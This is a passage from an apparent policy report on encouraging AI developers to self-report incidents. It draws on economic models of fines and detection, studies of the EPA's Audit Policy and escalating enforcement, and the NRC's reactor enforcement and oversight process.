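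Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a similar problem in companies' monitoring of their own employees. Monitoring prevents some offences but helps the authorities discover the rest. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of incidents at a company from ten to six but doubles the chance that the regulator detects each one, from 15 to 30 per cent. The company can then expect 1.8 fines instead of 1.5, even though it has become safer. A larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive. At $1 million per fine, monitoring adds $300,000 to expected penalties, and at $10 million it adds $3 million.

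The remedy in both cases is to fine companies more if they did not investigate. In the brewery-style example, a $2 million fine for a company that never investigated would raise its expected cost to $300,000, the same as for one that did. But regulators can rarely see how thoroughly a company investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three indirect signs.

The fine can depend on how the regulator found the problem. In the article's example, revealing documents turn up in 70 per cent of detected cases at companies that investigated, but only 20 per cent at companies that did not. The regulator can therefore charge less when it finds such documents. For $300,000 of harm, fines of $400,000 with documents and $2.4 million without them give both kinds of company an expected cost of $300,000. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but its equations require four-thirds.) An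 AI regulator following this rule would reduce the fine for a company with a thorough internal incident review, even though the review had supplied the evidence.

Another sign is whether the company fixed problems worth fixing. The regulator adds a fine when it finds a problem that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. A developer could not then defend itself by saying that it never ran an inexpensive scan of its agents' logs.

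The third sign is disclosure, since a company cannot report in detail what it has not found. But companies choose what to disclose, and they might report minor problems in the hope that the regulator will look less closely for serious ones. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the violations companies disclosed to the US Environmental Protection Agency were minor compared with those the agency found on its own.

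### Using a company's record when the law caps fines

In the example with collateral costs, a silent company had to face a penalty of $8.7 million, far above the $1 million maximum under SB 53. Winston Harrington's 1988 paper *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* suggests a way to make up some of the difference. The regulator divides companies into a trusted group, which it rarely inspects, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. A trusted company that breaks the rules moves to the strict group. A company in the strict group that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

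Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this scheme on 114 students. In the setting where the scheme should have mattered most, complying cost 200 experimental dollars a round. A student in the strict group who broke the rules had a 50 per cent chance of being inspected and fined 300. The expected fine was therefore 150, so breaking the rules was cheaper than complying in a single round.

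Over many rounds, a student in the strict group did better by complying until released than by always breaking the rules. A student found complying had a 90 per cent chance of returning to the trusted group, where the chance of inspection was 20 per cent and the fine was 50. If next round's costs count for 90 per cent of this round's, complying until released costs a total of about 877, compared with 1,500 for always breaking the rules. Harrington called this extra incentive to comply "leverage". It disappears if the chance of release is only 10 per cent, because complying then costs about 1,737. As in Scholz's pollution game, the regulator has to forgive companies that improve.

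The students responded less sharply than the theory predicts. They complied 63 per cent of the time in the strict group, against a predicted 100, and 11 per cent in the trusted group, against a predicted zero. The low figure in the trusted group reflects a drawback of the scheme, which gives companies in good standing an incentive to cheat. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that the result depends heavily on companies being identical and the regulator knowing their costs, neither of which is true of AI developers. *Regulatory Dealing* suggests that companies may also comply when fines are low because the agency tolerates some breaches in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

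Harrington's idea is useful for self-reporting because years of close inspection can count as part of *S*. In the earlier example, a $1 million fine would be enough if a company caught hiding an incident would also lose $7.7 million through extra audits and slower releases. A regulator needs inspection powers to make that threat.

### When an amnesty weakens prevention

An amnesty that brings in more reports can also lead to more breaches. Suppose a developer could save $200,000 by skipping a required test, and there are no collateral costs. If it would pay $300,000 after reporting the breach and expects to pay $300,000 if it stays silent, it runs the test. If the regulator lowers the penalty for companies that report themselves to $100,000, the developer can skip the test, report the breach and gain $100,000.

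*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) similarly concludes that where deterrence is already weak, discounts for self-reporting can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. Guerrero and Innes found some support for this in data on industries across American states from 1989 to 2003. Limited immunity for companies that audited and reported themselves tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently because it encouraged audits, while broader immunity increased it.

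An amnesty is less risky when reporting has high collateral costs. A developer that will lose $5 million in lawsuits and customers after any report has little reason to skip a test to save $200,000, even if the regulator never fines it. Skipping the test becomes more tempting if the regulator also promises secrecy. Suppose confidentiality reduces the collateral cost *c* from $5 million to $2.5 million. Silence still costs the developer $2.7 million, so the regulator can fine reporters $200,000 without discouraging them, and should if it wants to maintain the same deterrence. The regulator therefore needs to set the fine and the degree of confidentiality together.

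*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) recommends high penalties, with reductions for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. A company that met all its duties would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection, so one that caused $300,000 of harm with a 30 per cent chance of detection would pay $1 million. A company that failed in its duties would pay more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more generous, proposing reduced penalties or immunity for AI companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. It excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases, which limits how much this leniency weakens prevention.

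### When rivals learn from a warning

A company that reports a danger may also lose ground to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves. A rival learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier, but also infers that the developer may have made progress, which makes catching up more valuable. Developers with the largest leads lose most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18 per cent of advanced developers with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones.

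Rewards for reporting, which in this model could include safe harbours, lead to more warnings but also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one. The units in Ding's model are abstract, and the accident figures for each case are relative to a world where nobody can send a warning.

| Reward for reporting | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
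|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 (the safest level) | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.159 |

With no reward, a developer that warns only to prevent an accident will do so only when the warning reduces the overall risk, counting the rival's reaction. A large enough reward can lead it to warn even when that increases the risk. Adding a confidential channel that the rival can't see helps more than any change in the reward, even though Ding assumes that confidential reports protect fewer people. The parameters are illustrative, so the size of the improvement means little, and a leak would reduce it. Judging by the model, though, the most advanced developers, whose incidents a regulator most needs to know about, may also need confidentiality most.

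### Where frontier AI does not fit

All these calculations depend on *p*, which developers may not know even for their own incidents. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered only 20 per cent of samples in the runs behind two reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents. In the example where reporting pays once *p* exceeds 56 per cent, a company that estimates *p* at 50 per cent will stay silent even if the true figure is 70 per cent.

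The chance of detection can also rise after a company decides whether to report. OpenAI said it would need months to review its agents' activity logs, and it has been notifying dozens of third parties, any of which can tell a regulator or a journalist what happened. Companies that underestimate the chance of detection will stay silent too often, so regulators could encourage reports by publishing how they learned of past incidents.

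Kaplow and Shavell's basic model also assumes that an examination accurately shows whether someone broke the rule. After an AI incident, the company and the regulator may both be unsure. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that it broke a rule, the fine it expects to pay if caught falls by half. Its collateral costs hardly change, because customers may leave and victims may sue whether or not it broke a rule. In the earlier example, the penalty would therefore have to double, to about $17 million, to make reporting worthwhile. Clearer reporting duties would help, because a company would then know that failing to report was itself an offence.

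Kaplow and Shavell's assumption about harm is harder to fix. They assume that the largest possible penalty is at least as great as the harm, and their best policy still allows some harmful acts because preventing all of them would cost too much. Money can compensate for much of the damage from a stolen database, but not for loss of life. Even for financial damage, the fine might have to be enormous. If an AI-assisted attack did $100 billion of damage and had a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty would equal the harm only if the fine were about $333 billion. A discount may still persuade a developer to report a near miss before such an attack, but the regulator cannot rely on the threat of a fine to prevent the attack itself.

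## What has environmental enforcement shown about self-reports and escalation?

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered smaller fines to companies that report their own violations. Researchers have used its records to study which companies report themselves and whether they comply better afterwards. More reports have not always meant better compliance.

### The terms of the Audit Policy

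The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One part recovers the money the company saved or earned by breaking the rule, which the agency calls the economic benefit. The other part is punishment and grows with the seriousness of the violation. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the revised version of its Audit Policy, waives the entire punitive part for a company that meets nine conditions.

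| Condition | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | An environmental audit or a compliance management system found the violation |
| Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or settlement required the monitoring that found it |
| Prompt disclosure | The company wrote to the agency within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law says so |
| Independence | It came forward before an inspection, a lawsuit, a whistleblower's report or imminent discovery by a regulator |
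| Correction | It fixed the violation, normally within 60 days, and remedied any harm |
| Prevention | It agreed in writing to take steps against a recurrence |
| No repeats | The same facility had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the company had no pattern of them across its facilities in the past five |
| No excluded violation | The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no existing order or settlement |
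| Cooperation | The company gave the agency the information it needed |

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets a 75 per cent cut in the punitive fine. Suppose a factory saves $40,000 by skipping required tests and faces a punitive fine of $200,000. If inspectors catch it, it pays $240,000. If it reports itself and meets all nine conditions, it pays only the $40,000 it saved. If it found the violation by chance but meets the other eight conditions, it pays that $40,000 plus a quarter of the fine, or $90,000 in total.

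The agency gives two reasons for keeping the right to collect the $40,000. Companies that put off spending on compliance should pay for the delay, as late taxpayers pay interest, and companies that obeyed the law should not lose business to rivals that saved money by breaking it. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, adds that without this rule a company could break the law on purpose and then report itself. The rule would remove the profit from the scheme in the previous section, where a developer skips a $200,000 test and reports the breach. The cost of a skipped test is fairly easy to work out, but it would be much harder to estimate what a developer gained by releasing a model three weeks before a rival.

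The 21-day disclosure period, up from 10 days in the original policy, starts when any employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis to believe that a violation has or may have occurred. The test is what a prudent person with the same information would have believed. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by saying that its investigation is unfinished, and EPA advises companies in doubt to disclose and let the authorities decide.

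The word "voluntary" refers to how the company found the violation. A company can earn the discount for a report that the law required, but not for a violation that a compulsory emissions monitor detected. An AI regulator that copied this condition would exclude much of what developers find, because their legally binding safety plans already require them to run many tests.

The exclusion for repeated violations is strict because it counts earlier violations even if the company received a discount for them. By April 2000, the agency had never refused a discount under the exclusion for serious harm, though that exclusion also looks strict. Companies may have left serious violations unreported, or the agency may have read the exclusion narrowly.

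The policy lowers the penalty for reporting but does little about the collateral costs described in the previous section. The EPA generally won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the last eight conditions, but the Justice Department makes the final decision, and individual managers remain liable. The agency also publishes its settlements and opposes state laws that keep environmental audits secret.

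### Who comes forward

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number of disclosures had risen every year. The agency surveyed companies that had already used the policy, and 88 per cent of respondents said they would use it again. The survey provides no evidence about why other companies did not use it.

In Stafford's data, about 5 in 10,000 of the roughly 631,000 facilities under hazardous waste rules disclosed a violation of any environmental law in 2001. Regulators detected hazardous waste violations at about 1 in 100 that year, twenty times as many. Inspectors visited only 3 per cent of facilities and found violations at around a third of those. They tend to visit more suspicious facilities, so the true violation rate across all facilities was probably lower than a third, but it was surely far above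 the disclosure rate.

The economic models predict that companies will report more when they think inspectors are likely to catch them. Short and Toffel tested this in "Coerced Confessions" (2008). According to the summary in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007), facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for attention. The obvious explanation is fear of detection, but regulators also tend to pursue facilities with more violations, which have more to disclose.

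Stafford similarly found that facilities disclosed more often if inspectors had visited them in more of the previous five years. The almost 90 per cent of facilities with no visit in that time disclosed less often. Stafford could not separately estimate which facilities had a violation to disclose, so the same doubt applies.

Some states grant immunity from civil penalties to facilities that disclose violations. For a typical facility, such a law was associated with a rise in the annual chance of disclosure from about 0.02 to 0.04 per cent. Laws that only kept audit reports out of legal proceedings had no clear effect on disclosure. Stafford suggests that secrecy makes it safer for a company to look for violations but gives it no direct reason to report them.

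In contrast, *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the Audit Policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. The choice of comparison group may explain part of the difference in findings. Regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the comparison companies had probably been inspected more often than ordinary companies, which would make an effect of inspections on disclosure hard to detect.

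On balance, the evidence favours the prediction that a real chance of detection leads to more self-reports. This evidence is weaker than a single study would suggest, and none of it comes from an experiment in which regulators randomly chose whom to inspect.

### Mostly paperwork

Pfaff and Sanchirico used the Audit Policy's public files and found that companies disclosed mostly minor violations. The 2004 version of their paper, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, covers every case from 1994 to 1999, and according to Stafford, more than 90 per cent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. The 551 companies in the comparison also used the policy more for violations of reporting rules than for serious breaches of emission limits or permits.

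Some paperwork matters, because a factory that fails to report its toxic emissions leaves its neighbours and the regulator unaware of them. Companies also disclosed some more direct dangers, including illegal shipments of hazardous waste and missing pollution control equipment. But few used the policy to report the violations that an environmental regulator would most want to know about.

This may be partly because the EPA insists on taking back the economic benefit of a violation, even from companies that report themselves. Suppose a company saved $1,000 by forgetting a form, and the punitive fine is $20,000. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, staying silent costs $6,300 on average and reporting costs $1,000, so the company reports. Now suppose it saved $2 million by not installing pollution equipment, and the punitive fine is $200,000. Staying silent costs $660,000 on average and reporting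 costs $2 million, so the company does better to stay silent, even though the EPA would waive the whole punitive fine if it reported.

If regulators take back the economic benefit of a breach even when a company confesses, companies can't profit through planned confessions, but they also have less reason to confess to their most profitable breaches. Larger fines for unreported breaches or better detection would make them more willing to confess, whereas letting them keep the benefit would bring back the temptation to break the rules.

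Pfaff and Sanchirico offered other explanations, such as the cost of finding some violations. Their suggestion that companies disclose small violations as a distraction depends on what inspectors do after a disclosure.

### Fewer inspections after a disclosure

Stafford studied whether facilities that disclosed violations in 2001 received fewer hazardous waste inspections in 2002. Facilities that expect an inspection are more likely to disclose, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Stafford therefore estimated the decisions to disclose and to inspect together, using the state immunity laws to separate them. These laws give facilities a reason to disclose but should not affect which facilities inspectors visit.

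| Typical facility | Chance of inspection without a disclosure | Chance after a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No detected violation from 1997 to 2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one detected violation from 1997 to 2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

On average, a disclosure reduced a facility's chance of being inspected by about four-fifths. Facilities with poor records benefited most, because they would otherwise have been inspected most often.

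The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The hazardous waste data included only 325 disclosing facilities, followed for a single year. When Stafford looked only at the roughly 35,000 facilities that produced large amounts of waste, the estimated effect was similar but much less certain. In that group, the immunity laws no longer clearly affected disclosure, so they were less useful for separating the two decisions.

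If the effect is anywhere near this large, a company could report a badly labelled drum to make inspectors less likely to find a leaking tank. Stafford considered this a real danger but did not test whether companies did it. So few facilities disclosed violations that pausing inspections at all of them would have made little difference to national enforcement. The danger is greater in an industry with five or six important companies, where an undeserved pause for one could leave a large share of the risk unexamined.

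EPA officials did not openly promise fewer inspections. Their formal position was that audits do not replace inspections, and some were wary of companies that confessed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) quotes a former agency lawyer who said that staff tended to see a disclosure as a "red flag". One inspector said that a disclosure would make a company seem less suspicious, while another thought that a company that had made one mistake had probably made others.

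### Whether disclosers improve

An inspection holiday makes sense if a disclosure shows that the company can be trusted to police itself. Toffel and Short explain why a disclosure might show this. Good and bad companies alike can easily join a voluntary green programme or publish a code of conduct. Admitting a violation is riskier because it invites the regulator to look more closely, so a company with much to hide may not dare to do it.

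They tested the idea on plants regulated under the Clean Air Act, using inspection records from 1991 to 2003. The data had about 560,000 observations, each covering one plant in one year. They measured environmental performance by accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks from ruptured or overfilled tanks. Regular audits should catch worn equipment and poor training before they cause such accidents.

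On average, plants that had disclosed violations later had fewer such accidents, and regulators inspected them less. But the 2008 version found strong evidence of both effects only among plants with clean records. Among plants with poor records, it found no evidence of improvement and no significant reduction in regulators' scrutiny. Regulators appeared to distinguish between the two groups. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), concluded more broadly that disclosers improved both their legal compliance and environmental performance, and that the lighter inspection was justified.

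Stafford's results differ from those in the 2008 version. In the hazardous waste data, plants with poor records received the largest reduction in inspections, while in the air pollution data they received no significant reduction. The studies covered different laws and periods, and regulators may have behaved differently under each. The difference matters because a regulator that cut inspections most for companies with poor records would be rewarding the group in which Toffel and Short found no improvement.

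Disclosure may not have caused the later improvement, because plants chose for themselves whether to disclose. A new manager who cared about the environment, for example, could have led a plant to do both. The accident figures may also be unreliable, because they come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a national database that plants fill in themselves. Better audits would normally uncover more releases, which makes a fall in reported releases more convincing, but a plant that wanted to look good could have reported fewer.

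Pressure from the regulator may also make disclosures less valuable. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes research by Short, which found that companies did not improve their compliance when they took up self-policing because the EPA had threatened to punish them. In Short's view, coercion turns a question of honesty into "a cat-and-mouse game". Short also found no benefit from the common practice of requiring audits in enforcement settlements. James Salzman, a law professor and former environmental manager at the manufacturer S.C. Johnson, told the magazine that self-audits need strong support from senior management.

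Together, this result and "Coerced Confessions" show that inspections and enforcement can bring in more reports without making companies better at preventing violations. A regulator that sees more reports after a crackdown has probably gained information, but it should not assume that companies have become safer. If it is considering fewer inspections for a company that reports itself, the company's earlier record seems to be a better guide than the report alone.

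### What happens when penalties rise with each violation

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) looks at compliance more directly, by studying how the EPA enforces air pollution rules. The agency classifies each plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". High priority violators get more inspections and larger fines until they deal with their violations.

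In 2011, for example, after several minor violations at a Texas oil refinery, workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the refinery leaked benzene and other chemicals. Regulators made it a high priority violator. In 2012, they fined it twice as much for a small release as they had for similar releases before the leak. The higher fines continued until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, and it left the high priority group in 2013.

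A hypothetical example shows why rising fines might work better than equal ones. Suppose a plant will have four violations unless it spends $300,000 on a repair. If every fine is $50,000, the plant pays $200,000 in fines and never makes the repair. If the first fine is $20,000 and later ones are $150,000, the plant faces another $450,000 in fines after its first violation, so it makes the repair and pays only the $20,000 fine. Equal fines would have to exceed $100,000 each to prompt the repair at the same point, and a plant with only one accidental violation would then pay more than five times what it would under rising fines.

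Blundell and colleagues modeled this choice. Each quarter, the regulator decides whether to inspect and fine a plant and which group to put it in. The plant then decides whether to invest in pollution control, weighing the expense against the inspections, fines and loss of standing it expects. They estimated the plants' costs using about 2.3 million observations from 2007 to 2013, then calculated what plants would have done under different rules.

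In the working-paper version, by Blundell and colleagues (2018, revised 2019), an investment in pollution control was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000 for 96 per cent of plants. In a simpler calculation that treated all plants alike, being a high priority violator was equivalent to an extra fine of $10,900 every three months, perhaps because it harmed the plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours.

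If all violators had faced the same fines and the total amount of fines had stayed the same, the damage from pollution would have been 164 per cent higher. The agency could have kept pollution at its actual level with equal fines, but total fines would have had to rise by 519 per cent. In the working paper, equalising fines without changing their total also put nearly 23 times as many plants in the high priority group and required 120 per cent more inspections. Making fines rise more steeply would have had little further effect in the long run.

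Economists often recommend setting a fine equal to the damage done. According to the working paper, this would have reduced pollution but required much larger fines. Even when Blundell and colleagues scaled those fines down to keep pollution at its actual level, total fines rose by 413 per cent. Fines equal to the damage would be efficient if a regulator could impose them without expense or difficulty. Escalating fines are better if large fines are expensive to defend in court, politically difficult, or above a legal maximum.

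These numbers come from a simulation. The EPA never switched to equal fines, so no one has seen whether plants would respond as the model predicts. In the data, high priority violators received more inspections and larger fines, but they may also have committed worse violations, so the model has to separate the effect of priority status from the effect of severity. It also assumes that plants weigh their future costs carefully, although some may not know how to fix a problem.

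The study supports only part of responsive regulation. It suggests that a regulator should treat repeat violators more harshly and return them to normal treatment once they fix the problem, as Scholz's model also recommended. It does not test whether the first response should be persuasion, or whether firms resent a harsh first response. Escalation in the study depended on a plant's violations, and the study did not examine whether treatment should have escalated more slowly for plants that reported themselves.

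Pressure led plants to invest in pollution control, but in Short's research it did not make self-policing useful. This could be because an inspector can check that a refinery has installed a new monitoring system, but can't easily tell whether its staff are searching hard for violations. If so, escalation would be more useful for enforcing repairs that the regulator can verify, such as a stronger barrier around an AI test environment, than for making a developer search its logs thoroughly for problems.

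Air pollution also gives a regulator many chances to escalate, because most violations do limited harm and a plant usually has several. With frontier AI, a regulator may see only one or two incidents before a serious one. It could still escalate after near misses, but companies will report fewer of them if each report moves them closer to a harsher fine. The Audit Policy has this problem too, since receiving one discount can disqualify a company from another.

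### Effects on other companies

A fine can also influence companies that did not receive it. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward found that after a regulator fined one pulp or paper mill, other mills in the same state improved their compliance almost as much as the fined mill did. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. In 2008 work cited by Blundell and colleagues, they showed that stricter enforcement can lead even compliant plants to cut their emissions further below the legal limit.

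This is a reason for a regulator to fine some companies even when it could persuade them privately. If no other company hears about a settlement, the regulator loses most of the benefit that Shimshack and Ward measured. But they measured compliance with pollution limits, not willingness to report. Fining a company for the failure itself could still make its rivals less willing to report their own failures.

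### Who should choose the targets

Escalation and inspection holidays both give officials a good deal of discretion, which could lead to favouritism. Duflo and colleagues studied such discretion in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), using a field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The regulator greatly increased inspections at a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance at these plants rose only slightly. The researchers argued that this was because inspectors who chose their own targets had already been finding the most extreme polluters, and the random visits mostly reached plants with less to correct.

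The experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the American studies of disclosure, because it assigned the extra inspections at random. It does not show that discretion is always safe, since the Gujarat inspectors had some information about which plants were likely to be dirty, and their choices would have been less useful with poorer information. An AI regulator with few technical staff might choose badly at first, so some random checks would help it learn where its judgement was wrong.

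### The "compliance first" policy

In late 2025 the EPA adopted a "compliance first" approach, which prioritizes bringing companies back into compliance quickly over formal enforcement. The Audit Policy remains available, and companies now submit most disclosures through a website that, according to the EPA, processes routine civil cases automatically.

None of these studies can measure the effect of the new approach, because their data end in 2013 or earlier, but they do suggest what to look for. If the agency inspects less, companies may disclose fewer violations, since the facilities that inspectors ignored were the least likely to disclose any. If it stops raising penalties for repeat violators, the model of air pollution predicts more damage unless total fines rise a great deal. Pollution measurements that depend on neither the companies' own reports nor the number of inspections would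 be better evidence of whether the approach works than a fall in the number of fines, which would follow automatically from a decision to impose fewer.

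## How do nuclear regulators treat problems that plants find themselves?

Every operating American nuclear power plant has two federal inspectors based on site, whereas most of the facilities in the EPA's hazardous waste data had gone five years without an inspection. Nuclear plant managers therefore can't count on a problem staying hidden. The inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and can shut them down but seldom fines them. The NRC proposed no penalty against any reactor company in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agency's figures.

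### What a plant must report

Two federal rules govern most reports from reactors. The first, 10 CFR 50.72, gives a plant one hour to notify the NRC's operations centre of an emergency, four hours for events such as a shutdown that its licence requires, and eight hours for events such as the discovery that a safety system could not have done its job. The second, 10 CFR 50.73, gives the plant 60 days to send a written report on what happened, why, how dangerous it was, whether it had happened before, and what the plant is doing to prevent a repeat.

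Splitting the report in two lets the first notice be fast and incomplete. If engineers later find that the event did not meet the threshold, the plant can retract the notice. Plants must also report many events that do no harm. For example, a plant must report that a backup cooling system would have failed, even if nobody needed it, whereas SB 53 mostly covers actual harm.

Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2020) normally cites a plant for failing to report an event only if the plant knew about the event. The agency normally still cites a plant that knew the facts but misunderstood its duty to report them, though it may treat a late report as less serious than no report.

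On its own, this rule would reward plants for not looking for problems. But federal quality rules also require plants to identify and correct problems promptly. In 2025 the agency cited two plants, Susquehanna and Hope Creek, for failing to do so with faults in their emergency diesel generators, according to NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions*. An AI developer that never searched its agents' logs would breach a duty like this one even if it had no incident to report.

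### How serious is the violation?

The NRC sorts violations into four severity levels. For a power reactor, the base penalty at Level I is the legal maximum for one violation on one day, rounded down to the nearest $10,000. NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) keeps that maximum at $372,240, so the base penalty is $370,000. Base penalties for less severe violations are a percentage of that amount.

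| Severity level | Example from the policy | Base penalty for a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | A safety system fails when the plant needs it to stop a serious event | $370,000 |
| II | A safety system could not have stopped a serious event for an extended period | $296,000 |
| III | The same, but for a relatively short period | $185,000 |
| IV | More than a minor concern, with little or no potential for harm | Normally none |

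Below Level IV are minor violations, which a plant must correct but which inspectors don't normally write up.

A Level IV violation usually becomes a "non-cited violation". The inspector describes it in a report, but the agency issues no formal notice and the plant does not have to reply. To qualify, the plant must log the problem in its corrective action programme, the system it uses to track and fix deficiencies, and restore compliance within a reasonable time. The violation must not be wilful, with a narrow exception for isolated acts by junior staff that the plant itself reports to the agency.

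If the NRC has checked a plant's programme for fixing problems and found it adequate, the plant can avoid a citation even when an inspector found the violation. Without an approved programme, the plant can avoid one only if it found the violation itself. The NRC therefore rewards a reliable way of fixing problems more than any single admission. It is also more forgiving of repeat violations than the EPA. For violations that carry a severity level, a plant with an approved programme can avoid a citation even for a repeat, as long as the NRC did not find it.

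In the 2025 fiscal year, 362 of the 364 low-level violations at reactors were non-cited, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*.

### One violation, found twice

When the agency considers a penalty for a Level I to III violation, it asks up to four questions. Has the plant had another serious enforcement action in the past two years or since the inspection before last, whichever period is longer? Does the plant deserve credit for identifying the problem? Was its corrective action prompt and comprehensive? Do the circumstances call for raising or lowering the result?

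Suppose an invented plant, Marlow, changed a safety procedure without the required NRC approval. The NRC rates this violation Level III because it prevented the agency from reviewing the change. The violation was not wilful, but Marlow had another serious enforcement action a year earlier.

In the first version, a Marlow engineer discovers the missing approval during an internal audit. The plant tells the inspectors, restores the old procedure that day, and checks its other recent changes for the same mistake. It gets credit for both identifying and correcting the problem, so it receives a notice of violation but no fine.

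In the second version, an NRC inspector finds the change first, by comparing the procedure with the licence. Marlow's own staff could easily have made the same comparison, so the plant gets no credit for identification. The plant makes the same repairs, and the agency fines it $185,000.

| | Prompt and comprehensive correction | Slow or narrow correction |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow finds the problem | No fine | $185,000 |
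| The inspector finds it, and Marlow should have | $185,000 | $370,000 |

Who finds a problem matters less under the policy than the table suggests. If Marlow could not reasonably have found the problem sooner, the agency treats the problem as though Marlow had found it. And if Marlow had a clean record, the agency would not consider who found a Level III violation that was not wilful, and prompt correction would bring the fine to zero.

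A plant risks a larger penalty for hiding a problem than for reporting it. If Marlow's managers had known about the missing approval and hidden it, the violation would be wilful, and the agency could not treat their correction as prompt. The agency can also charge a separate penalty for each day that a plant knowingly leaves a violation of Level III or above uncorrected. Thirty days of maximum penalties would total about $11.2 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

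The $185,000 that Marlow saves by finding its own mistake is still small for a power company. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in under five hours. Its owners must worry far more about a long shutdown than about the fine.

In 2025 the NRC took 71 serious enforcement actions across everyone it regulates, including hospitals and industrial users of radioactive material. Morgan Lewis reports that 56 of them, or 79 per cent, were notices of violation without a fine. Twelve others came with proposed fines totalling $203,400, or about $17,000 each. The agency sees the high share without fines as a sign that most licensees find and correct their own violations. This is weak evidence, because a licensee with a clean record can also avoid a fine for a problem that an inspector found.

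The agency may also give up a penalty in exchange for more extensive repairs. In 2025 it identified six apparent violations at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois after an incident involving a wrongly positioned valve. After two days of mediation, the plant accepted a binding order to make wide-ranging changes, and the agency dropped the citations and any fine. Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) notes that the NRC typically seeks more from such settlements than it could get through ordinary enforcement.

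### Measured performance in place of fines

Most violations at reactors never enter the penalty process. Since 2000, the agency has assessed them under its Reactor Oversight Process, which gives each inspection finding a colour according to its risk, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (the highest). These findings don't normally lead to fines. The agency mostly keeps severity levels and fines at reactors for violations that had actual consequences, were wilful, or obstructed oversight, such as giving inaccurate information.

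The NRC combines the colours with performance indicators that the plants submit every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. It then looks up its response in a table called the action matrix.

| Column | Typical results | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green | Routine "baseline" inspection |
| 2 | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
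| 3 | A yellow result, or several white ones in one area | A broader extra inspection and meetings with senior officials |
| 4 | A red result, several yellow ones, or persistent problems | A plant-wide inspection and probably binding orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

The matrix resembles the enforcement pyramid, except that a plant moves up or down based on its measured safety and much less on its attitude. The colour of a significant finding depends on the risk, so a plant that finds a dangerous fault in its own equipment may still move to a worse column. This protects the public from a plant that readily reports its problems but is run badly, though it also means that a self-report can lead to more inspections.

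For 2025, 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the first column and five were in the second, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Because so many reactors share the first column, the ratings do little to distinguish among them.

The NRC has sometimes offered plants a safe harbour for violations they find through a voluntary search. When it introduced a new approach to fire protection, plants that adopted it had to re-examine old designs and were likely to find old mistakes. Under the 2020 policy, the NRC would normally take no action over a violation found this way if the plant corrected it, routine checks would probably have missed it, and it was not wilful. The agency kept the right to act on the most dangerous problems. It also normally penalised separately any failure to make a required report, even if it excused the original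 violation.

### Inspectors and workers on site

Resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, attend meetings and read the problems that employees enter in the corrective action programme. In the economic models' terms, this raises the probability of detecting small problems as well as disasters. One agency employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and described some of these as significant safety findings. The agency moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years, to limit the risk that they become too close to the plant's managers.

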